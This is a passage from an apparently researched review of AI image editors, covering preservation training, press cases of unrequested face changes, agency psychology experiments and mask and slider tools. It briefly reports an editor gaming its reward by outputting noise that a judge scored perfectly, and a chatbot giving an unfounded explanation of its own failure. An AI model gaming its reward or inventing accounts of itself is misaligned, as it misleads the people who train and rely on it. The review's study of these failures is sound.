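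Yin and colleagues train the editor itself to mark the area to edit, in what they call a visual chain of thought. Their version of Bagel first draws a mask on a copy of the source image, then uses the marked copy to guide the edit. They reward it for marking the right place and for making an edit that matches the mark. On their own test of 590 crowded scenes and precise descriptions, a judge based on GPT-4.1 gave it 8.53 out of 10 and the original Bagel 7.75. On the HumanEdit benchmark, PSNR rose from 22.2 to 23.0 decibels and the LPIPS distance fell from 0.172 to 0.107.

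They also tested a version in which separate programs drew the mask. Those programs located the target about as well, but the edits scored only 7.31, compared with 8.42 for the version that drew its own masks, before reinforcement learning. The network apparently uses a mask better when it has learned to draw and edit together. Puzzlingly, ordinary training on the same examples without the marking step gave a score of only 5.71, well below the original Bagel's. The examples came from FLUX.1 Kontext, and their flaws may have lowered the score, but Yin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

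### Whether preservation makes editors timid

Training an editor on preservation alone pushes it to avoid side effects by editing less. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the editor trained only on the preservation reward kept the most pixels unchanged, but its editing score fell from 6.04 to 5.09.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the absence of unintended changes, the editor produced nothing but noise after about 170 training steps. The vision-language model listed no unintended changes in these pictures, so they earned the maximum reward. Returning the source unchanged would have earned the same. When the researchers rewarded only the requested changes, the editor damaged the rest of the picture, and its EditScore fell to 4.09.

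Combining the two goals mostly keeps editors from changing too little. ARRO, Edit-GRPO and task-aware localisation all improved preservation in direct measurements, while the editors followed instructions at least as well as before, on average. GRAG did not do this with Qwen-Image-Edit. Averages can also hide losses on particular kinds of edit. With task-aware localisation, Qwen-Image-Edit got better at adding and removing objects, but its score for replacing them fell from 87.04 to 85.19.

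The greater risk is with edits to the whole picture. The correction by Libman and colleagues weakened all six such edits they tried and almost completely reversed a change of style. A new style or colour tone consists of many moderate changes spread across the picture, which the correction treats as drift. Yin and colleagues left global edits out of their training data, and their editor's score for style transfer fell from 4.49 to 3.83.

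This isn't inevitable, since ARRO's scores rose from 5.37 to 5.92 for changing a picture's style and from 5.74 to 6.53 for changing its tone, even though its training included only local edits. ARRO's rewards depend on what the instruction asks for, while Libman and colleagues' correction depends only on the size of each change. The difference matters for ordinary requests, because adjustments such as brightness and contrast were the second most common action requested on Reddit.

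## Complaints and press tests of editing tools in use

Researchers could test minimal-change training only on models they could retrain, but many people edit pictures with commercial products whose makers publish few failure rates. Much of the evidence about those products comes from user complaints and journalists' tests. These accounts can show that a failure happens and who suffers from it, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

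### Faces altered during another edit

In Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, a journalist describes posing in a spotted outfit with one arm out, as if holding a lead. Her partner uploaded the photo to an AI platform, which she doesn't name, and asked it to add a dalmatian. The platform added the dog but also gave her a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and neater eyebrows. Adding a dog didn't require changing her face, so these changes were clearly unintended.

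The journalist noticed the changes to her face before she noticed the dog, but her partner, who had requested the edit, didn't notice them. Raters who have never met her would be even less likely to spot them, so studies that rely on strangers may underestimate how often AI editors alter faces.

Friends then suggested turning her into Cruella de Vil, the villain of *101 Dalmatians*. The new picture had a tighter smile, tauter skin and a bad wig. These changes are weaker evidence of a fault, because a request to turn someone into a film character allows much more change to the face.

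The first edit fits the tendency of AI editors to make pictures prettier, which researchers measured using image-editing requests from Reddit. The journalist wonders whether AI tools have learned the internet's ideals of attractiveness. That is plausible, but her case can't confirm it, and experiments haven't settled the question.

Tara Well, a psychologist at Barnard College, told Marie Claire UK that people who repeatedly see a slightly enhanced version of themselves may come to feel that their real face is the odd one. People who choose a beauty filter know about it, but they may not notice a change they didn't request. The article cites no experiment on this. It describes another journalist, Kish Lal, who asked the chatbot Claude to assess her appearance. Claude told her that her eyebrows would look better if they were more manicured. Lal had always loved her bushy brows, but she booked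 an appointment to have them done. Because she had asked for an opinion, her reaction doesn't show how people respond to a photograph that an editor has improved without telling them.

Naomi Bowman's experience is harder to blame on an unclear request. Bowman, who has sight in only one eye, asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a picture. ChatGPT changed her face and evened out her eyes, according to the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*. She explained that she had an eye condition and told it to leave her face alone, but that didn't help. Conventional software could have blurred the background with a mask and left her face untouched. OpenAI has released several image models since the article appeared in October 2025.

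Altered faces are not always flattering. For Digital Camera World's *I asked ChatGPT to edit my photos using these prompts*, a journalist had ChatGPT generate a new image from a selfie. She thought the result didn't look much like her and complained of leathery skin and bloodshot eyes. A bias towards attractive pictures can't easily explain this, but an editor that generates a face anew can make it either more or less attractive than the real one.

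She then uploaded a different selfie and asked for features more like the ones in it. ChatGPT replied that it would add long lashes and give more definition to her eyes, lips and brows while preserving her "natural beauty". She had asked for a better likeness, but part of this plan sounds more like a makeover. She could at least read the plan and object to it.

### Photographs edited by someone else

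Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister easily. In a workplace newsletter photograph, she saw herself with smooth skin and no redness or hard skin on her hands. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that someone had apparently used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images, not to change how anyone looked. Morgan said AI could wipe out in seconds the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through.

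Canva, which makes design software, replied that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was investigating. It hasn't confirmed a cause. If a tool generated the rearranged images from scratch, it would have redrawn everything, including Morgan's skin. Someone may also have used a retouching feature, perhaps without realising what it would do.

The cause is also unclear in a complaint from Stanford University. *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a student said AI edits to a promotional picture for the university's dining service had changed his race and gender. An editor could have done this while carrying out another request, or someone could have asked it for different-looking people. The effect on the student would be the same, but only an unrequested change would be a fault in the editor.

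Neither Morgan nor the student is known to have taken part in the editing. A selection tool or an undo button would have protected them only if the person editing had noticed the change, and a colleague putting together a newsletter may not look closely at anyone's hands. Other people could already see the edits by the time the people in the pictures saw them.

### Requests to look "normal" or "more western"

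BBC Wales also tested how five AI tools treat people with visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. According to Tech Times UK, the testers uploaded photographs with the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences. Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI refused, stressing the importance of identity and representation. When given a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok again made the change.

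This test can't explain what happened to Morgan, because the testers asked for the person to change. It shows how the tools handle a vague word. "Normal" could refer to someone's clothes, expression or pose, but three tools responded by producing a face without a visible difference. They left the clothes and hair as they were, so these edits would have scored well on most measures of preservation.

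The test was also very small. An editor that complied with only half of such requests would still comply twice in a row a quarter of the time, so the results don't show that ChatGPT and Grok always comply. Gemini's change of behaviour shows that a single attempt can be misleading.

The Guardian ran a similar test with pictures of women in hijabs (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab at the testers' request. These edits followed the instruction, so the objection is that the tools should have refused. Gemini removed a hijab when the testers asked it to make a woman look more "western". This guess at the meaning of a vague word relied on a stereotype, since many women in western countries wear hijabs.

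Refusing every request of this kind would also cause problems. People on Reddit often ask for help removing acne from a photograph, and an AI editor can't reliably distinguish a temporary spot from a permanent feature. It also can't determine whether the person asking is the person in the photograph. The television presenter Katie Piper, who had hundreds of operations after an acid attack in 2008, criticised someone who had uploaded her photograph to Grok and asked it to "fix her face". Grok would have received the same photograph and instruction if Piper had made the request herself.

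### Strangers added by Apple's reframing tool

Some editing tools add unexpected things even when the user types no instruction. Apple's Spatial Reframing, which came to iPhones with iOS 27 in September 2026, simulates a different camera position. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* explains that the user drags the picture to a new viewpoint and AI generates the parts the original photo didn't capture. AppleInsider's *Spatial reframe in iOS 27 is a neat trick* had already advised readers not to push the tool too far.

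Soon after the release, a Reddit user reframed a photo of a horse and found a man in it whom they didn't know. TechRadar's *iOS 27’s new Spatial Reframing tool puts ‘random dude’ into Redditor’s photo* reports that the original had shown a tiny bit of a hat. A user in the forum thread *The new iOS 27 photos reframe feature experience* tried the tool on a picture of Mr. Met, the mascot of the New York Mets baseball team, and it turned a foot to the right of the mascot into a whole person.

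The forum user had deliberately chosen a difficult picture, with netting in the foreground and text on a scoreboard. The tool allowed only a limited change of viewpoint, which reduces how much it has to generate, but it still added a person who wasn't in the original.

Whether these strangers count as unintended changes is debatable. A photographer who had stepped to one side might well have seen more of whoever was wearing the hat, so the new viewpoint may require an extra person. But the tool had no information about what that person looked like. It could have kept the hat partly hidden or left that part of the picture out, and many users would probably prefer either to a made-up man in a family photograph.

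Two reports can't establish how the tool works, but they suggest that a small visible part of a person may trigger the problem. Researchers could test this by cropping the same photographs to include or exclude the hat or the foot. Benchmarks that use only tidy pictures with complete figures would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

### What happened after complaints

Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer, uploaded a full-length photo of herself to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 to get a more striking headshot. She specified that her left arm was missing from below the elbow. ChatGPT repeatedly gave her two arms or a metal device in place of a prosthesis. After the BBC looked into the problem in October, she tried again and got an accurate picture.

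OpenAI told the BBC that it had recently made "meaningful improvements" to its image model, and that it was refining its later stages of training and adding more diverse examples to reduce bias. A change to the model could explain Smith's success, but results also vary from one attempt to the next. Bowman was still having trouble with how the tool edited her eyes at the time, so any improvement didn't help everyone.

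Smith had also asked ChatGPT why it found the image so difficult, and it answered that it didn't have enough data. That answer is not good evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any record of its own training. OpenAI's statement makes it more likely that a shortage of varied examples was a cause, but the company didn't say what had gone wrong in either woman's case.

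Other companies paused or removed features. PetaPixel's *Post-Processing* news page reported in July 2026 that Tinder had paused an AI photo-editing tool after it "creeped out" a woman. Marie Claire UK reports that Meta removed a feature that let people generate images using others' likenesses, after widespread user anger. The complaints about Meta concerned consent, not inaccurate edits. These decisions show that complaints can influence a company even when nobody knows how common the problem is.

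### A photographer's test of AI retouching

Some professional photographers have criticised AI retouching for years. PetaPixel asked one of them, Joe Fraga, a portrait photographer in Salvador, Brazil, to check whether six common criticisms still hold. gen-ai.news' *A Portrait Photographer Puts 6 Common AI Retouching Myths to the Test* (2026) summarises the test, which Fraga ran on client work. Two of the criticisms were that AI retouching always looks plastic and that it can't handle diverse skin tones accurately.

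According to gen-ai.news, AI editing tools still fall short in some ways but have improved in others. The site adds that early retouching tools had a reputation for overprocessing skin and flattening its texture, so some of the criticism may be out of date.

One good portrait shows that AI retouching doesn't always look plastic, but not how often the results look natural. Fraga's test also concerns a different problem from the complaints by Bowman and Morgan. A photographer who opens a retouching tool wants the skin to change and can judge whether it has changed too much. Bowman wanted a blurred background, so retouching her eyes would have been a mistake even if it were done flawlessly.

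### How common these failures might be

Even a tiny failure rate could keep the press supplied with new cases. OpenAI's tools produce roughly 4 billion images a week, so if one in a million came out badly wrong, there would be 4,000 failures a week, even though almost every user was satisfied. But many people never notice a subtle change, as the dalmatian picture shows, and most who do probably don't contact a journalist.

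An average failure rate could also hide a serious problem for a minority. The charity Changing Faces estimates that around five million people in the UK, roughly 7% of the population, have a visible difference, according to Tech Times UK. If an editor erased that difference in 10% of pictures of these people and never altered anyone else's face, its overall failure rate would be only about 0.7%, assuming its users' pictures reflected the population.

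A systematic audit would therefore have to report results for each group separately. Researchers could ask an editor to blur the background in photographs of people with and without visible differences, and could also vary age, skin tone and body shape. The instruction must give no reason to change the person, as "make this person normal" would. Researchers would need to run each edit several times. People who know those in the photographs should then check the results.

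Automatic face recognition would make such an audit cheaper, but it could introduce bias. The BBC cites a 2019 US government study which found that face recognition algorithms were far less accurate at identifying African-American and Asian faces than Caucasian ones. Newer algorithms may do better, but if they share this weakness, a program that checks whether an edited face still belongs to the same person would be least reliable for some of the people the audit was meant to protect.

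## Interviews and experiments on the feeling of losing control

People complain when an editor changes something they didn't mention, but their complaints don't explain why the result can feel like someone else's decision. Psychologists study this question as part of the sense of agency, the experience of having caused and controlled an outcome. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes two levels of it. The feeling of agency is a background sense of being in charge, which people rarely notice. The judgement of agency is the one they make when they consider whether they caused something.

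People's sense of how much control they have is not a reliable guide to what they caused. Pedestrians press the button at a crossing and feel that they have changed the lights, but a survey that Moore cites found that most of the buttons in New York did nothing. A person could likewise feel in control of an edit they hardly influenced, or feel they had no control over one that followed their instruction closely.

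### The comparator model and Wegner's three conditions

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain has a desired outcome and sends a command to the muscles. It uses a copy of the command to predict the outcome, and the senses then supply the observed outcome. Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024) set out three comparisons between these outcomes in *Who did it?*. The last column applies them to a request to remove a sign from a wall.

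| Outcomes compared | What the comparison tells the person | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Desired and observed | Whether they reached the goal | The sign is still there |
| Predicted and observed | Whether they caused the result themselves | The sign is gone, but a passer-by has a different face |
| Desired and predicted | Whether they have enough control to reach the goal | The user expects the face to change whatever they type |

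The sense of agency depends more on whether the result matches what the user predicted than on whether it meets the user's goal. This would explain why even a pleasant surprise can feel foreign. If the editor returns a better sky than the user had imagined, the user has reached the goal but did not predict the result.

The model fits painting with a brush better than typing an instruction. Someone painting over a sign can predict the effect of every stroke, while someone typing "remove the sign" can predict the letters on the screen but not the bricks that will replace the sign. Applying the model to AI editors therefore extends it from bodily movements to ideas about a picture.

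The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed an explanation that depends much less on movement. In his view, people infer they caused an event from how well it fits their thoughts. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone who looks at a tree on a windless day and thinks a certain branch is about to move. The branch moves, and later it moves again just as the person expects. The person would probably begin to feel that they were moving it.

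Wegner and Wheatley name three conditions for the feeling of having caused an event. The thought has to come shortly before the event (priority), the event has to match the thought (consistency), and there must be no other obvious cause (exclusivity). For example, someone who thinks of a tree branch moving would not have this feeling if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if a passing lumberjack moved the branch.

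Suppose a user asks an AI editor to remove a sign from a photo, and it also changes a passer-by's face. The user wasn't thinking about the face, so the change lacks both priority (the thought comes before the action) and consistency (the thought matches the action). It also lacks exclusivity (the thought is the only apparent cause), because the editor is an obvious rival cause. Even a perfect edit lacks exclusivity, since the user knows that the software chose the bricks that replaced the sign. *The experience of agency* explains that, on Wegner's account, agency comes in degrees and is strongest when all three conditions hold. An AI editor that never made a mistake might therefore still give people a weaker sense of agency than a brush does.

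Moore thinks both explanations are partly right. In the theory he helped develop, people combine several cues and give most weight to the most reliable one. Typing a sentence gives them little basis for predicting the result, so the finished picture should matter more. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) adds that learning whether an action succeeded can change how much agency people claim for it afterwards, even if the action was nearly identical. This matters for editing with words because the user types the same sentence whether the edit succeeds or fails.

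### The gulf of envisioning

Users can also lose control earlier, while they are working out what to type. Interface designers have long described two gaps between people and software. The gulf of execution separates what a person intends from the actions the software offers, and the gulf of evaluation separates what the software produces from the person's understanding of it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models narrow the first gulf, because users don't have to find the right menu, but create a new one, the gulf of envisioning.

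The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intention and an instruction that anticipates what the system will do with it. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps: not knowing which tasks the system can do (the capability gap), how to word the request (the instruction gap), and what result to expect (the intentionality gap). Someone removing a sign from an image may not know whether the editor can leave a face untouched, may not realise that they need to mention the sign's shadow, and can't picture in advance the bricks that will replace the sign.

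In the researchers' example, someone asks a language model to "write a toast for Taylor". The writer knows that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and likes golf, but the model has only those five words. The argument draws on theories of how people plan and solve problems. It doesn't measure how wide this gulf is, and it concerns language models more than image editors. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts the gulf as a core design challenge, and calls for easier ways to guide models and for models that understand users better.

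*Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) found similar difficulties with pictures. Participants used a camera that makes an AI image from a written prompt. The researchers identified four points at which the result could depart from what a person wanted: the intention itself, the wording, the software's interpretation of the wording, and the image it then generated. Participants also disagreed about how much they had contributed, although they had all pointed the camera, chosen a model, entered a prompt and pressed a button.

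People with looser expectations could explain an odd picture afterwards as one reading of their prompt. This is harder for people who have a definite result in mind, and more than half of those asking for edits on Reddit did. The same unexpected result may therefore bother someone repairing a family photograph much more than someone trying out the tool for fun.

### The "Who did it?" experiment

Didion and colleagues tested how people react when an image tool does more than they asked. They used DragGAN, which lets the user move a point on a picture, such as a lion's nose, to a new position. The model then generates a picture with the nose there and the rest of the head turned to match.

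Dragging can have side effects. If the model learned from many pictures of foxes with their noses low in the frame, moving a lion's nose down can turn the lion into a fox. The researchers used such quirks to prepare four kinds of result:

- **Realistic:** the same lion or person in the requested position.
- **Changed:** the requested position, but a different animal or person, such as a fox instead of a lion or a child instead of an adult.
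- **Distorted:** a warped face, still recognisable and roughly in position.
- **Abstract:** shapes, colours and textures in which nobody could recognise the original.

The changed pictures come closest to an AI editor's unintended changes, because the tool carried out the request and also altered something else.

Twenty-eight people in the United Kingdom each edited 48 pictures online, half of lions and half of people, with 12 results of each kind. A red dot marked the starting point, and they clicked inside a green area to choose where it should go. The new picture appeared 200, 450 or 700 milliseconds later. The researchers had generated the possible results in advance to control the delay and the kind of picture.

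After each edit, participants estimated the delay, choosing from options between 50 and 850 milliseconds. They then gave a number for how strongly they felt that they had created the image. The number measures their judgement of agency. The estimated delay is meant to reveal the background feeling without asking about it, through an effect called temporal binding. People tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time than they really were. The researchers calculated

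binding score = actual delay − estimated delay,

so a 450-millisecond delay that felt like 350 would score 100. They took a higher score as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. People differ in how they judge time and use numbers, so the researchers rescaled both measures to each person's own average and spread.

The ratings fell as the results differed more from what a user would expect. Realistic pictures had the highest average rating, followed by changed, distorted and abstract ones. The kind of result accounted for about 61% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors in the analysis.

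The equivalent figure for binding scores was only 16%, and the pattern differed. Abstract pictures had the highest average score, significantly above changed and distorted ones. Realistic and changed pictures did not differ significantly.

According to the paper's text, ratings differed at the 0.001 significance level between every pair of picture types except changed and distorted. A figure caption, however, describes the differences between all four types as significant. Both could be true if ratings of changed and distorted pictures differed at a weaker level, such as 0.05, but the paper doesn't report that level. The discrepancy doesn't affect the difference between realistic and changed pictures, which matters more for AI editors.

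Didion and colleagues also measured how far each result differed from the starting picture. The ratings seemed to follow local differences, such as the average change in each pixel. The researchers suggest that participants may therefore have rated how much the picture had changed instead of how much control they felt, but they describe this analysis as speculation.

### Whether an editor can surprise people without weakening control

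Didion and colleagues found similar binding scores for realistic and changed pictures, and infer that a tool can go beyond a user's request and still maintain the user's sense of agency. The experiment supports this inference only weakly.

Failing to find a significant difference among 28 people doesn't show that there is none. To show that, the researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and then rule out anything larger. If a non-significant result were enough, we would also have to accept the implausible conclusion that an editor could ruin a picture without weakening the user's feeling of control, because the binding scores for realistic pictures did not differ significantly from those for distorted or abstract ones either.

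It is also unclear what the binding score measures. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) points to studies in which binding occurred when people only watched an action. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found comparable binding without an intended action. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*, a growing body of research suggests that binding reflects cause and effect rather than intention. In the DragGAN experiment, the click always caused the new picture, so people could have perceived that link without feeling responsible for the fox.

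Didion and colleagues suggest that attention or arousal could explain the high scores for abstract pictures. They also suspect that their row of answer buttons drew people towards the middle of the scale, which could have hidden real differences.

They still consider the background feeling important because they think people's judgements build on it and designers can influence it more easily than they can influence users' stories about themselves. But abstract pictures had the highest binding scores and the lowest ratings, which is hard to explain if judgements build on that feeling. A user deciding whether to keep an edit must also judge it consciously, and the ratings, which clearly fell when the lion became a fox, measure conscious judgement more directly.

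The task differed from ordinary AI editing. Participants did not type instructions, and the pictures were AI-generated images of lions and strangers. Participants had far less reason to care about these pictures than the woman whose face changed when her partner asked for a dalmatian. Three-quarters of the results were also abnormal, so participants may have stopped expecting realistic ones. An unrequested change might disturb people more in their own photographs and after a run of successful edits.

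### Newer experiments on instructions and prompts

No experiment seems to have measured how much control people feel when a typed instruction leads to unrequested changes in their own pictures. The closest newer evidence comes from *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), which studied how much control people feel when a computer carries out an order. In the first experiment, a key press caused a beep, a computer voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. The 35 people analysed perceived the delay before the beep as shorter than it was, but the delay between the voice and the movement as longer. This suggests they felt that they had caused the beep but not the movement.

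The second experiment used a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. The analysis included 47 people. In some rounds, players chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The voice announced the direction and the ghost moved.

Players again showed binding for the computer's first response, the voice, but not for the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction did not affect binding. When the researchers asked them directly, however, players mostly judged that they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction. If they had pressed the space bar for a random move, they mostly judged that they had not caused it, even when it won them points.

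A good result was therefore not enough to make people feel they had caused it. Someone who types "make it nicer" may likewise take little credit for an edit they like, because the editor made the choices. But when players gave a specific order, the computer in the game always followed it exactly and did nothing else, so the experiment can't show how an unrequested change would affect their judgement.

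Detailed instructions may also make people feel that the result belongs to them. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people wrote short stories themselves or gave an AI system prompts of different lengths. The feeling of ownership grew with prompt length until the prompt was about 75% to 100% as long as the story. The researchers think this was partly because longer prompts led to stories that resembled the prompts more closely.

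A picture can't repeat the words of a prompt in this way, so the effect may be weaker for images. Ventura and colleagues found that long instructions can lead open editors to over-edit, so a user who writes a long, careful request might feel more attached to it but have less control over the edit.

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tried giving people control before they saw any picture. They argue that a polished first result anchors users, who then react to the AI's choices and stop exploring what they wanted. Before generating an image, their tool, built at Google DeepMind, shows users questions with several possible answers and the assumptions the AI has made, such as a table in a scene of a cats' party. Users can correct these assumptions or let the AI decide.

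Eight colleagues used the tool for half an hour to make pictures, stories and videos. They rated its effect on their agency, control, ownership and authorship (willingness to claim public credit) from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. Agency averaged 4.09 and control 3.89, but ownership averaged 3.22 and authorship 2.75. All eight reported that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did.

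Although one participant chose between options at every step, they felt no ownership of the final product and weren't sure it was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they would have felt more ownership if they had started with a complete idea of their own. Clarifying questions can therefore give people more choices but still leave them feeling that the AI decided what the options were.

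The study had no comparison group, and participants compared the tool with others from memory. They also worked for the institution that made the tool, and they created new pictures instead of editing existing ones. The study did not test the argument about anchoring, because it assigned nobody to see a finished picture first. The ratings fit the finding in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) that people kept some sense of control when they could adjust and reverse what the AI had done.

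### What users of image tools say

Professional users have described a loss that would remain even if the editor followed instructions better. Swift and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill*, studied forum posts about a Photoshop tool that generates new content in an area the user selects. They collected 2,666 posts in November 2023 from three Reddit forums and the photography site DPReview, then analysed the 566 that were relevant.

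Many users were enthusiastic about the tool. They removed blemishes and power lines, extended pictures to fit a poster, and said they finished half an hour's work in 30 seconds. One said their working day had fallen from ten hours to two and that they earned more. Others found the tool hard to steer when they started from an empty canvas, so some made smaller edits or treated it as a "word brush". One user found it helpful for clean-up but still got "more predictable results" by hand.

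These complaints about predictability concern results that users didn't want. Other people were unhappy even when the tool worked, because they had enjoyed retouching and felt less accomplished now that it was so easy. Wegner's exclusivity condition could explain this, since the picture may be exactly what the user intended even though the software did most of the work. A more accurate editor would address the first kind of complaint but could make the second worse.

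Some users also lost control because Adobe's content rules blocked requests that the company's software classed as illicit. People who worked with nude models complained of constant warnings. Other users wanted strict rules to prevent fake nude pictures of real people.

The study doesn't show how common these views were, since it reports themes instead of counts. People who post on forums may also have stronger opinions than other users. Generative Fill limits edits to a selected area, so its users had less reason to worry about unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture.

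For *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), Liu, Kwan and colleagues studied how artists and hobbyists learn to use image tools. They interviewed 8 people, surveyed 159 and observed another 17 at work. Most tasks were to make new pictures, but some were to change a picture's style or turn a sketch into a finished image.

Several interviewees found the tools' vocabulary confusing. Faced with terms such as "training dataset", one responded, "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing." In the survey, 52.8% of respondents preferred to learn from third-party tutorials and 29.6% by experimenting. Confusing terminology was the most common reason for avoiding tutorials.

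Ten of the 17 people in the user study said beforehand that they understood how AI image tools work. But five of the 17 thought the AI searches for pictures online and combines them, and another five thought it retrieves pictures from an existing collection. When a result was wrong, some blamed their own prompt. One said the AI had "tried its best" to follow the instructions.

Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people tended to attribute correct outcomes to themselves and incorrect ones to the system. The artists may differ because they believe the prompt determines everything. If so, they could learn the wrong lessons from their mistakes. A tool that starts from random noise can produce a better picture on the second attempt by chance, and a user who has just changed a word will probably credit the new wording.

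People also hid or overlooked their confusion. One participant said he was not confused by a task that was supposed to produce a cat, although the first few pictures contained no cat. When the researchers asked him later, he admitted it had been a little confusing. Questionnaires about control may miss similar difficulties, especially when someone is watching.

Liu and colleagues also gave participants a short comic-style guide to how image generation works, which they used for half the tasks. Sixteen of the 17 said it helped them understand how the AI makes pictures from text. With the guide, average satisfaction was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 without it, and confusion was slightly lower. The researchers treat these ratings only as background to the interviews.

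Four participants resisted the guide because they feared it would limit their creativity. One said she doesn't like guidance when doing something creative. Another preferred to follow his own instincts but said he would recommend the guide to newcomers in his field.

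## Studies of finer control: regions, sliders and editable settings

The instruction "make the sky a bit darker" doesn't specify where the edit applies (does the sky include its reflection in the lake?), how strong it should be (how much is "a bit"?) or which property to change (the brightness, the contrast or the blue itself), so the editor has to infer all three. If one is wrong, the user can only type another instruction, and the editor may then infer all three again. Researchers have built tools that let users set each one separately, but few have tested whether such tools make people feel more in control.

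### Marking where an edit applies

A mask specifies where to edit, but joining the new content to the old is hard. KV-Edit keeps the encoding of everything outside the mask fixed and generates only the inside. This protects the background well but can leave broken objects at the border, especially if the mask is rough. *CannyEdit* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows a KV-Edit result that contains a fragment of an extra cat.

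Their own method protects the background less rigidly. The program first runs the generation process backwards, from the source image to the noise that would lead back to it. It also makes an edge map, a line drawing of the contours in the picture. An add-on network called a ControlNet turns these lines into guidance that holds the new picture to the old layout. The program stores this guidance and then generates the edited picture, adding the guidance only outside the mask:

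Z ← Z + β × (1 − E) × C,

where Z is the network's internal description of the picture, C is the stored guidance, E is 1 in the area to edit and 0 elsewhere, and β sets the strength, normally 0.8. One text describes what should appear inside the mask, and another describes the whole finished picture, so that the new object fits its surroundings.

A user who wants to add an object can't outline it, because it doesn't exist yet. CannyEdit therefore also accepts a rough oval or a single point. If the user gives a point, E is highest at that point and falls with distance from it. Partway through generation, a segmentation model outlines the forming object, and this outline becomes the new mask. Without this step, a score for similarity to the source image fell from 87.5 to 70.2 out of 100 for edits that started from a point, and from 88.7 to 84.1 for those that started from an oval.

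Xie and colleagues tested how precisely editors could place a new object inside an oval. CannyEdit used the oval as its mask. FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit take no mask, so the researchers drew the oval on the picture in red and told these editors to put the object inside it and remove the line. They scored each result by dividing the area where the object and the oval overlapped by the total area the two covered, so a perfect fit would score 1. CannyEdit scored 0.89, Kontext 0.68 and Qwen-Image-Edit 0.34. Kontext tended to make the object too large, and Qwen-Image-Edit often put it in the wrong place.

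This comparison favours CannyEdit, because the other editors had to interpret a drawing that they may never have been trained to follow. But it suggests that drawing on a photograph is a poor substitute for a real mask. Adding coordinates to the prompt, with a phrase such as "near the point (0.6, 0.644)", had mixed effects. Kontext's similarity to the source rose from 83.1 to 84.9, while OmniGen2's fell from 76.5 to 68.9.

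CannyEdit's softer protection preserves the background less accurately than KV-Edit does. On PIE-Bench, the background had a PSNR of 32.2 decibels with CannyEdit and 35.9 with KV-Edit, which correspond to typical errors of about 2.5% and 1.6%. But CannyEdit's edits looked more natural. When 96 people without special training saw a real photograph beside an edited one and had to pick out the edit, they found KV-Edit's 87% of the time and CannyEdit's 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers showed them only edits that had followed the text well, so these percentages leave out the failures.

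A mask also doesn't specify what should change inside it, so CannyEdit still depends mainly on the text for that. It can add, remove and replace objects, but it can't perform many freer edits, such as transforming a person while keeping them recognisable. Xie and colleagues recommend it for users such as interior designers, who need a particular object at an exact place and size, and recommend instruction-based editors for open-ended work.

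### Setting how strong an edit is

Instruction-based editors normally carry out each instruction at one fixed strength. *SliderEdit* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt to give a dragon golden skin and make it breathe fire. Running the prompt again may produce a different dragon, but the user has no systematic way to get slightly golden skin and a huge flame.

SliderEdit gives each instruction its own slider. To build it, the researchers trained an editor to ignore instructions, which it can then do by degrees. They froze the original network and added an adapter, a small set of trainable numbers. During training, the original network receives the prompt without one of its instructions, such as the one about fire, and predicts the direction in which the picture should move. The network with the adapter receives the full prompt. Training adjusts the adapter until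 the two predictions match:

loss = ‖v_adapted(gold and fire) − v_original(gold only)‖².

The adapter changes the network's weights from W to W + α × ΔW, but only for the tokens of the instruction it should suppress. The slider sets α. At 1 the instruction has no effect, at 0 it has its full effect, and below 0 the editor exaggerates it. The same adapter works for instructions that were not in its training data, so nobody has to build a separate slider for smiles, snow or rust. The researchers mostly used a simpler form of training that suppresses the entire prompt, and the resulting adapter still worked for individual instructions. They also made a version for prompts with a single instruction, which applies the adapter to every text and image token.

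The obvious alternative is to change the weight on the sentence, as users of InstructPix2Pix could. Zarei and colleagues compared the two approaches on edits to faces with FLUX.1 Kontext. In the table, "strongest edit" is the closest match between the edited image and a description of the requested result at any slider position. Higher scores are better in the first two columns, and lower scores in the third.

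| Method | Strongest edit | Smoothness | Change in facial identity |
|---|---|---|---|
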